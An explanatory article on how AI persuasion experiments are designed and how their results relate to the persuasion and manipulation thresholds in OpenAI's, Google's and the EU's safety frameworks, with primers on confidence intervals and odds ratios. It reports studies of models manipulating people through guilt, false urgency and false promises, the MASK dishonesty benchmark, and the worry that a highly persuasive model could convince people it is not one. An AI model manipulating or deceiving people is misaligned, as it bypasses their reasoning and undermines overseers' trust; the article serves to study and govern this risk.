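# Translating persuasion experiment results into dangerous capability thresholds

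## Persuasion experiments and capability thresholds

A persuasion experiment measures how far communication, in this case a conversation with an AI model, changes what people believe or do. The change counts as persuasion whether the methods are legitimate or manipulative. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer has committed to adding safeguards. Persuasion experiments have become relevant to these thresholds because some developers now list manipulation among the severe risks they test their models for, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the experiments supply much of the evidence on whether a model can change people's minds.

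### How an experiment runs

Most of these studies have a similar design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) recruited adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants first rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to exchange between two and ten messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and others to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating among people who talked with the persuader minus the average in the control group.

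Persuasion experiments need a control group even when each person gives a rating before and after, because ratings also change for reasons other than the persuasive message. People answer carelessly the first time, think again, or guess what the researcher hopes to see. Participants in the control group do the same, so subtracting their average change from the treatment group's removes these effects.

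Researchers choose the comparison condition, or baseline, that the control group receives to fit the question. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants chatted with the same bot about travel. Half the study's topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, and merely using a chatbot might have changed opinions on those. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants watched an unrelated video and others watched a human advocate argue the case. The measured effect is always relative to the baseline and can change when the baseline does.

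Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference between groups to the conversation. If participants could pick their own group, people already wavering on the issue might choose the chatbot more often, and their later change of mind would look like an effect of the chatbot. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. It does not make the participants representative of the wider public. That would require random *sampling*, which recruiting volunteers from a crowd-work site does not provide.

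The protection also weakens when participants leave partway through. If a pushy model annoys the most stubborn participants into quitting, those who stay will look more persuadable than the whole group was. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this by rerunning their analysis with each leaver's first rating in place of the missing second one, which assumes that nobody who left had changed their mind.

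Some studies measure actions as well as opinions. One outcome in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) was whether participants signed a petition. The analysis adjusted for each person's prior support for the petition, a common step that reduces noise in the estimate.

### Averages, intervals and significance

In a hypothetical study of 2,000 participants, half talk with the model and the other half are the control group. The final ratings on the 100-point scale average 55 for those who talked with the model and 50 for the control group, so the average effect is five points.

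That figure could result from everyone moving by five points, or from one person in ten moving by fifty and the rest staying where they were. These cases are hard to distinguish experimentally because nobody can observe both what a person thinks after the conversation and what the same person would have thought without it.

The five points are also an estimate. A different random draw would have put different people in each group and produced a slightly different answer. How different depends on how much individual ratings vary and on how many people took part. If ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 25 points (roughly, the typical distance of a rating from the average), the standard error of the difference is

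√(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,000) ≈ 1.1 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from 2.8 to 7.2. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. With only 100 people in each group, the same five-point difference would have an interval from about −1.9 to 11.9.

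Statistical significance comes from the same arithmetic. The researcher assumes that the conversation makes no difference (the null hypothesis) and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. That frequency is the p-value. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In a simple comparison like this one, that is equivalent to the 95% interval excluding zero, or excluding one if the study reports an odds ratio instead of a difference.

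So the invented study is significant and its smaller version is not, although both found an effect of five points. It would be a mistake to conclude from the smaller study that the model is harmless, because the study was too small to rule out harm. It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a significant effect is a dangerous one. With 100,000 people in each group, an effect of half a point would be significant, with an interval from about 0.3 to 0.7. Significance is evidence that an effect exists, but a p-value can't establish whether the effect is large enough to worry about.

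If a study tests twenty outcomes on a model that persuades nobody, on average one will come out significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Researchers therefore demand stronger evidence from each test when they run several. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) corrected for this because they ran eight such tests in each of three subject areas.

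### What a safety framework does with a test result

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and only some cover persuasion or manipulation.

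These documents centre on what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as if-then commitments. The developer commits to taking certain steps if a model turns out to have a certain ability, and this condition is the capability threshold. The developer might guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely against theft, restrict or monitor how people use the model, or hold back its release.

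Most developers set thresholds on capability, which they can test before release and which has some connection with danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, reviews the alternatives. The most direct would be to limit risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI lacks aviation's long accident records and well-understood ways of failing. The computing power used in training is easy to check but is a poor guide to what a model can do. Some developers start from intolerable outcomes and ask whether a model could uniquely enable them. The Forum concedes that capability is still an indirect proxy for risk, since it leaves out how people will use the model.

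Developers derive their thresholds from threat models, which are accounts of how an AI model could lead to catastrophe. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main paths to severe harm and sets each threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. The threshold for manipulation is qualitative and doesn't specify a number of points or a percentage.

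Google sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds. Developers test models at intervals, and a model can improve between full assessments, so alert thresholds flag models that might reach the capability threshold before the next assessment. They can draw on expert judgement as well as test scores. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely, with outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response, which often means new safeguards. If the examination finds that the model is still far from the capability threshold and the risk is acceptable, the company may instead adjust the alert threshold. A developer can therefore report that a model has crossed an alert threshold while maintaining that the model is not dangerous.

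In a safety report, "no threshold reached" could refer to either line, and the evidence needed to support the claim differs a good deal between the two.

### Persuasion and harmful manipulation

Persuasion includes both a doctor convincing a patient to take a medicine by explaining the evidence and a fraudster frightening someone into emptying their bank account. Frameworks that address persuasion are meant to guard against the second kind, not against good arguments.

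Persuasion and manipulation are usually distinguished by how the influence works. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, ties persuasion to reasons that people can inspect and reject, and says manipulation forgoes that process by deceiving them. (He uses "persuasion" only for the fair kind, which is narrower than the usage here.) Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation more broadly, as deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason, with deception as one special case. Exploiting a bias or a moment of panic would count too, even if every statement were true. Harmful manipulation is used here in this broader sense, to mean persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning.

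On that definition, manipulation wrongs a person even if it fails or does them no damage. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm, and distinguish it from outcome harm, which occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that is against their interests. Some rules depend on outcomes instead. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

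Even people who look only at process dispute the boundary. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influence without a person's full awareness or understanding, and add that researchers disagree about how to identify it in practice. For example, a chatbot might list true and alarming facts about a disease to someone it has correctly judged to be anxious. Whether this is information or exploitation depends largely on the intention behind it and on the listener's state of mind, and a rating on a 100-point scale measures neither.

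Some evaluators do not try to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a significant shift of opinion as success at "persuasion and manipulation". By that standard, a model that used sound evidence to correct someone's false belief would have demonstrated a dangerous capability.

### Efficacy and propensity

Two measurements follow from the distinction between outcome and process. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after exposure to the model, relative to the comparison condition. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work.

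The experiment described above measures efficacy, but measuring propensity requires reading what the model wrote. Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to search the persuader's messages for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency, and calculated the share of messages that contained at least one. A model could appeal to guilt in every message without convincing anyone, or convince many people without using any of the eight tactics.

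Efficacy counts change produced by fair argument as well as change produced by manipulation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues named their measure *persuasive* efficacy. This is a serious problem for using it as evidence about a manipulation threshold, because efficacy might rise from one model to the next only because the newer model knows more facts.

The design of the experiment can partly separate the effect of manipulation from that of other persuasion. In the Google DeepMind study, one group talked with a model instructed to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked with a model that had the same hidden goal but no such instructions, and that the researchers had told not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards. Comparing the first two groups comes closer to isolating what manipulation adds, but the test is imperfect. The second model may use manipulative tactics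 unprompted, and the first may use guilt and urgency in place of arguments that would have worked better. The difference could therefore be near zero even if the tactics had some effect of their own.

### From a measured shift to a severe harm

If nothing went wrong in the invented study, it shows that a conversation with this model moved these participants' average rating by about five points compared with whatever the control group did. A capability threshold concerns severe harm in the world, which the study did not measure. Getting from the study's result to a threshold therefore takes several further inferences, each of which can fail on its own.

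Translating a persuasion result into a capability threshold requires attention to the metric and the comparison condition. A five-point shift on a rating scale does not mean that five in a hundred people changed their vote, and odds ratios and standardized effects need their own conversions. Outperforming a chat about travel shows that a model can persuade, but judging the added danger also requires knowing what a leaflet or a human campaigner would have achieved.

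Exposure to AI persuasion in experiments also differs from exposure in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) treats a single, overt conversation inside a survey as the conventional approach in this research. Participants are paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how far people would keep up demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey, which suggests that the laboratory figure may be too high. It could also be too low, because people who use the same assistant for months may come to trust it in ways that ten messages cannot reproduce. Research ethics also rules out inducing real harm, so experimenters work with fictitious investments and small bonuses.

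Experimental results may also not apply to the people a manipulator would target, who may be lonelier, older or more credulous than the volunteers on a crowd-work site, or may live in another country. Recruiting more volunteers from the same site narrows the confidence interval but does not correct for this difference.

The last link is a harm scenario, which describes who uses the model, on whom, and what happens if it works. Without one, we cannot judge whether five points is a lot. A much smaller shift could decide a referendum that stands at 50.5 to 49.5 if it reached enough voters and lasted until polling day, but probably not one that stands at 70 to 30. For investment fraud, the average effect hardly matters because the damage falls on the few people who hand over their savings. A model that leaves 99 listeners in 100 unmoved could still ruin many people.

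## What the published thresholds say

A threshold that an experiment could test would specify an outcome, a comparison, a population and an effect size. The developer would also have to commit to act once a model reached it. The texts published by OpenAI, Google and the European Union each leave some of this unspecified, and none gives an effect size.

### OpenAI's scale of 2023

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It listed persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons (OpenAI, 2023). Each category had a scale from low to critical.

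For persuasion, the scale ranked a model by the kind of human persuasion it could replace. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a canvasser's doorstep conversation or a highly polished podcast, is rare because it takes a lot of human work. A model could produce unlimited persuasion up to its own level of skill at almost no cost, so it could be a concern even if it were no better at persuading than people are.

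The four levels were:

- Low: the model's content is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- Medium: it matches typical human-written content, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person picked at random.
- High: it is "empirically comparable" in effect to a "country-wide change agent".
- Critical: it can convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

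OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to continuing development only of models that scored high or below. If a model scored high before safeguards, the company also had to protect it more strongly against theft.

An experimenter could test for the medium level by comparing how much two groups' opinions change. One group would read a newspaper opinion piece or talk with a stranger, and the other would read text written by the model or talk with it. The result would depend on the article, the stranger and the topic, none of which OpenAI specified.

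It is hard to see how anyone could do the same for the high level, although OpenAI's use of the word "empirically" implied that it could be measured. OpenAI did not explain what a country-wide change agent is. It may have meant someone like the leader of a mass movement. Such leaders work through reputation and organisation over many years, and researchers cannot randomly assign participants to a country that has one.

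The critical level has no human comparison. It refers to a share of the population, "almost anyone", which is the closest the scale comes to a number, and it requires people to act, not just change their opinions. This makes it easier to rule out than the high level. If a model could get almost anyone to act against their own interest, an experiment that tested this would find a very large effect, so a shift of only a few points would be good evidence that the model was far below the critical level.

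There is also a tension at the medium level, because OpenAI allowed itself to release medium models even though it wrote that they would significantly aid biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams. It compared using one to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. The scale's limit was based on how persuasive each piece of content was, but the harm OpenAI described at this level came from the amount of content. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to revise them.

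### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the ability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or could exist, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
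- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

Three areas met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It mentioned its definition of severe harm in the same sentence but did not work through the criteria one by one. It also left persuasion out of its research categories, a second tier for risks that it does not yet understand well enough to track. One of these categories, long-range autonomy, still touches on persuasion because it covers models that can carry out an attack without human direction, including by deceiving people when the attack requires it.

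Some of the criteria give stronger grounds for excluding persuasion than others. A manipulated election might kill nobody and destroy no property, so it could fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm even though most people would call it severe. Persuasion may also fail the measurability criterion, which requires tests that track the harm itself, because persuasion experiments measure changes of mind. The requirement that a risk be new is a weaker reason to exclude it. Propaganda and fraud are old, but OpenAI's definition of a new outcome includes one that was previously out of reach at that scale or cost, and in the 2023 version OpenAI had warned that persuasion could be done cheaply at scale.

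OpenAI now relies mainly on rules about how people use its models. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists three measures. The first is the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave, which forbids using them to manipulate political views. The other two are restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI says that many of the problems also need society-wide solutions. It cites its work on C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject in Florida and California.

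These measures can catch misuse that a test before release would miss, such as a campaign that uses a mediocre model at high volume. But they mostly take effect after release, and they depend on OpenAI noticing the misuse. A high persuasion score could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model under the 2023 rules, but it no longer can under the current framework.

The fullest objection came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that other parts of OpenAI and society at large should handle medium-level persuasion, but argued that even the high level was too serious for OpenAI to hand over to others. He also argued that no public response could cope with a model at the top of the scale, which could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests.

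Mowshowitz thought that only the fifth criterion could technically exclude persuasion, and that it did so for a bad reason. He agreed that it makes sense to leave out harms that people can repair once they notice them. But the harm from persuasion may not be repairable in this way, because the people who would have to repair it might already have been persuaded not to want to. A critically persuasive model could presumably also convince people that it wasn't one.

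This is a good argument against treating every persuasion harm as reversible. It gives no reason to think current models are near such a level, but a framework of this kind exists to prepare for abilities that models do not yet have. If OpenAI was right that the extreme case is remote, keeping a threshold there would have required little of it beyond testing.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, collected other reactions to the change. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution and other policy institutes, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion might be far more dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Her objection also applies to the old scale, which at levels below critical never specified whom a model had to persuade. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit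 that fights manipulated media, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were growing more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems seemed to be approaching them.

Goldman and Kahn also quoted people who did not criticise the change. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe interpreted it as moving persuasion from a core risk to a matter for society, regulators or product rules. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation found the decision reasonable, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk of a model helping someone build a weapon. That difficulty is real, but on its own it is a better reason to put persuasion in a research category than to give it no category.

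### Google's exploratory level

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps the level but still labels it exploratory, and Google warns that it may change substantially.

A model reaches the level if its manipulative capabilities are strong enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, and if that change would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Most of these terms are imprecise.

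"Systematically" presumably rules out a model that succeeds only now and then, or only with unusually gullible people. "Substantially" refers to the size of the change. Google does not define either word, so a reader cannot tell whether a shift of five points on a rating scale, or one person in twenty changing their vote, would be substantial. Since the threshold covers both beliefs and behaviour, a study that records only opinions cannot supply all the evidence needed.

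The change also has to result from interaction with the model. In a blog post, Google DeepMind (2026) likewise says the level concerns direct exchanges between people and AI. A model that wrote thousands of misleading articles for other people to post would not obviously count. OpenAI's 2023 scale covered such articles because it applied to static content as well as conversation.

The change must happen in "identified high stakes contexts", but the framework doesn't list them. Whoever chooses the test topics therefore partly decides what the threshold means. If a model is dangerous in a context that nobody has identified, such as a custody dispute or a religious conversion, an assessment could miss the danger.

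Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a small chance of an enormous harm can count as much as a near-certain moderate one. OpenAI says how many deaths or dollars in damage make a harm severe. Google sets no figure, so it is unclear whether a billion dollars lost to fraud or one overturned referendum would count as severe.

A footnote settles what "additional" means: more harm than in a world without generative AI. This baseline has some surprising consequences. Suppose a fraud ring with human callers could phone 100,000 people and talk 2% of them out of their savings, which makes 2,000 victims. With a model that convinces only 1% but can hold two million conversations, the same ring would have 20,000. The model is half as persuasive as a human caller, and yet it adds 18,000 victims. (Whether convincing one person in a hundred would be a "substantial" change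 is another thing the wording leaves open.)

Because the baseline is a world without generative AI, a new model can also exceed the threshold without being more persuasive than its predecessor. If both models exceed it and are equally persuasive, an experiment comparing them would find no difference. A control group that has no conversation is not a good stand-in for the baseline either, because a world without generative AI still contains advertisers, campaigners and con artists.

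If a model reached the level, Google could still release it outside the company, but would first have to build safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or monitoring how people use it. It would then have to prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In judging what is acceptable, Google may conclude that its release adds little risk if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. Under the framework, Google therefore compares a model with a world without generative AI when deciding whether it is dangerous, but may compare it with a world that already has similar models when deciding whether to release it.

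Google recommends protecting the model's weights with a security standard designed to withstand insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It sees no need for costlier measures here because it expects manipulation to do harm more slowly than the alternatives and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI made a similar argument about society-level solutions when explaining why it removed the category, whereas Google uses the argument to choose the strength of a safeguard.

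A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk and needs no further justification. For weapons and misaligned AI, Google has also defined lower levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. It has no lower level for manipulation, so any manipulation risk short of severe harm counts as acceptable. The result therefore depends heavily on how Google's assessors interpret "substantially" and "severe".

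### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on a large scale. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in final form in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. According to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament complained in April 2025 that a draft of the code made it optional to test models for their potential to spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

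The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, is firmer and requires every signatory to analyse four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the targets are a large population or a few decision-makers with a great deal at stake. It lists persuasion, deception and individually tailored messages as the means. The drafters are particularly concerned about conversations over many turns and influence that people do not know about or cannot reasonably detect.

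The definition covers both large populations and people in powerful positions. An average effect among survey volunteers is at least relevant to the risk for large populations, but it provides very little evidence of whether a model could mislead a finance minister or a general, where a single success might be enough.

Companies that sign the Code must define measurable risk tiers for each risk they identify. The tiers must be based on what the model can do, and may also include its propensities or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached so far. A company may use another criterion where tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the four named risks. Manipulation is one of the four, so the Code, on its face, does not allow a signatory to say that manipulation is too vague for a tier.

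Each company must also describe the safeguards needed at each tier, estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

The Code does not contain a tier for manipulation, and nobody seems to have one ready to use. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to follow the Code. For cyberattacks, METR proposed a tier defined by a model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a typical human expert eight hours. For chemical and biological weapons, it referred to events that kill more than 100 people. For harmful manipulation, it noted that the company should define a measurable tier, but left an ellipsis in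 place of the definition. It listed safeguards and pointed to two persuasion studies as possible tests, but warned that benchmark scores in general do not map clearly onto real-world harm.

CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a joint taskforce of the companies that signed the code used part of its third meeting to discuss how to define realistic manipulation scenarios, for example through chatbots or widely distributed AI-generated content. The scenarios are meant to guide testing, and a tier would be hard to write without them.

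The Code has also brought manipulation back into OpenAI's published rules. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets its legal duties in Europe and California, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. The manipulation section is a short paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and repeats its view that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release.

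The document is a public summary, and OpenAI may have defined a tier in the fuller framework. But if the summary reflects the whole framework, OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires both a measurable tier and monitoring after release.

OpenAI's 2026 document also sets a lower standard of severity than its 2025 framework. The 2025 standard was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 document includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars in losses, from a single incident. A large enough investment fraud could meet that standard. If OpenAI left persuasion out in 2025 because the harm wasn't severe enough, that reason is now weaker, at least under the 2026 document.

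The obligations took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale harms that providers must address. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, or have it taken off the market.

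According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and may use its formal powers, including fines, if these are not sufficient. Because the Code is voluntary, the fines are for breaching the underlying duties in the Act, and a company could try to show that it meets them in some other way. So the AI Office and companies will probably first work out in private whether a vague tier for manipulation is good enough.

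### Other developers

When OpenAI dropped persuasion, Mowshowitz noted that similar frameworks at other companies had never included it. Anthropic had explained in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but thought the ability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Anthropic has since signed the European Code, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists it among the signatories with Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Like them, it must therefore define a measurable tier for manipulation, whatever its own policy covers.

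Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for persuasion. OpenAI credits the framework as one source of the five criteria that persuasion later failed to meet. Mowshowitz traces the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable to Meta in particular.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did publish a number in its framework of August 2025, though for something else. It undertook to keep its models' rate of dishonesty below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as true. This limits a model's propensity to deceive and leaves its efficacy open.

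Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark risks it considers intolerable. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment. The 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the lab's report on its own tests, placed most of the models it examined in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none in the red. Because of how the lab counts success, a yellow rating is better evidence that a model is persuasive than that it is manipulative.

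The numbers in OpenAI's documents all measure the eventual harm, in deaths, injuries and dollars. Experiments measure how much people were persuaded. The table shows what the main texts provide between these two measures.

| Text | Outcome | Compared with | Population | Number for the persuasive effect | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, high level (2023, dropped in 2025) | Persuasive effect of the model's content | A "country-wide change agent" | Not specified | None | No release until safeguards lower the risk to medium |
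| OpenAI, critical level (2023, dropped in 2025) | Action against a person's own interest | Nobody | "Almost anyone" | None | No further development until safeguards lower the risk to high |
| Google, exploratory level (2025, kept in 2026) | Changed beliefs and behaviour, leading to severe harm | A world without generative AI | People in "high stakes contexts", not listed | None | Safety case before outside release; stronger security |
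| European Commission, Code of Practice (2025) | Distorted behaviour or beliefs | Not specified | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | None; companies must set a measurable tier | No release while the risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI, governance framework (2026) | Influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns | Not specified | The public | None published | Mainly monitoring after release |

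## What odds ratios, percentage points and standardized effects mean

The thresholds published by OpenAI, Google and the European Union give no number for the persuasive effect. Experiments measure it in units that are easy to confuse. Researchers can correctly report the same result as 0.36 standard deviations, 0.49 points on a five-point scale or 21 people in a hundred. Readers need to know the unit to judge whether an effect is large enough to matter for a threshold.

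### Odds ratios

The odds of an outcome are the share of people who show it divided by the share who don't, or p/(1 − p). If 20 people in 100 sign a petition, the odds of signing are 20/80, or 0.25. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups:

odds ratio = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the share among people who talked with the model and p₀ is the share in the comparison group. An odds ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

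Odds ratios are common because logistic regression, the usual method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. Applying an odds ratio also never gives a share above 100%, as multiplying the share itself can. Doubling a share of 60% gives 120%, but doubling the equivalent odds, from 1.5 to 3, gives a share of 75%.

The drawback is that the same odds ratio can describe very different changes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), for instance, gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change against a comparison without AI. Turning that figure back into a share of people requires the share in the comparison group:

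p₁ = OR × p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

If 10% of the comparison group hold the belief, this comes to 0.36 ÷ 1.26, or 28.6%. The table gives the result for other starting shares.

| Share in the comparison group | Share at an odds ratio of 3.6 | Percentage-point shift | Times as many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 28.6% | 18.6 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 78.3% | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 97.0% | 7.0 | 1.1 |

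An odds ratio of 3.6 corresponds to a shift of at most 31 percentage points in the share of people who hold the belief, which occurs when about 34.5% of the comparison group hold it. The actual shift could be a small fraction of that maximum.

The model card's "3.6x" means that the odds of belief are 3.6 times as high with the model as with the comparison. It does not mean "3.6 times as persuasive", even roughly, because the number of believers grows by nearly as much as the odds only when belief is rare. If 50% of people believe with the comparison, 1.6 times as many believe with the model.

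The phrase "times as persuasive" is also a problem because it should compare two effects, but an odds ratio compares two end states. Suppose 50% of people hold a view after reading a leaflet and 78.3% hold it after talking with a model, an odds ratio of 3.6. If 45% would have held the view anyway, the leaflet moved opinion by 5 points and the model by 33, nearly seven times as much. If only 10% would have, the leaflet moved opinion by 40 points and the model by 68, which is 1.7 times as much.

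An odds ratio adjusted for people's starting views can be much larger than the odds ratio for the whole group. Suppose half the participants are sceptics, of whom 10% would agree with a statement without the model, and half are sympathisers, of whom 90% would. If the model multiplies the odds of agreement by 3.6 in each half, these shares rise to 28.6% and 97.0%. Across everyone, agreement rises from 50% to 62.8%, an odds ratio of only 1.7.

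Someone who put the adjusted figure of 3.6 into the formula with the overall share of 50% would get 78.3% and more than double the true shift. The experiment could be flawless and this would still happen, because odds ratios do not average across groups in the way that percentage points do. (The shifts of 18.6 and 7.0 points in the two halves average to 12.8, which is correct.)

### The 81% and 64% figures for GPT-4

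Probably the best-known odds ratio in this field comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 is now several generations old, but people still quote the study's two headline figures, and often misquote them.

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 adults in the United States through Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024. Each had one ten-minute written debate with either another participant or GPT-4, on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so many people argued for a position they did not hold. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

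The experiment varied three things at once:

- whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4
- whether the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, which the researchers told GPT-4 to use in choosing its arguments
- whether people tended to hold weak, moderate or strong opinions on the topic

This makes twelve combinations, with 50 debates in each. The analysis reversed the ratings of participants who argued in favour, so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. It then estimated the odds of ending above any given rating, adjusting for each person's rating before the debate.

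People who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal details had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without them (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This is an odds ratio of 1.81 (1.26 to 2.61). When GPT-4 had no personal details, the odds were 21.9% higher than with the human opponents, but the interval, from −16.2% to 77.3%, includes zero. Humans who received personal details did no better than humans who didn't.

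The slightly different figure of 81.7%, which is also cited, comes from the preprint, which EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion* summarised before the journal version appeared.

The 81% is an increase in odds, so it does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% of people, or 81% more people than a human did. If participants had a 50% chance of ending above a given rating after debating a human, they would have a 64.4% chance after debating personalised GPT-4. That is an increase of 14 percentage points, or 29% more people.

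The paper's other headline figure, also 64.4%, comes from the same arithmetic, since odds of 1.81 to 1 equal a probability of 1.81 ÷ 2.81. In the abstract, Salvi and colleagues report it as the share of debate pairs in which GPT-4 was more persuasive, counting only pairs where AI and humans were "not equally persuasive".

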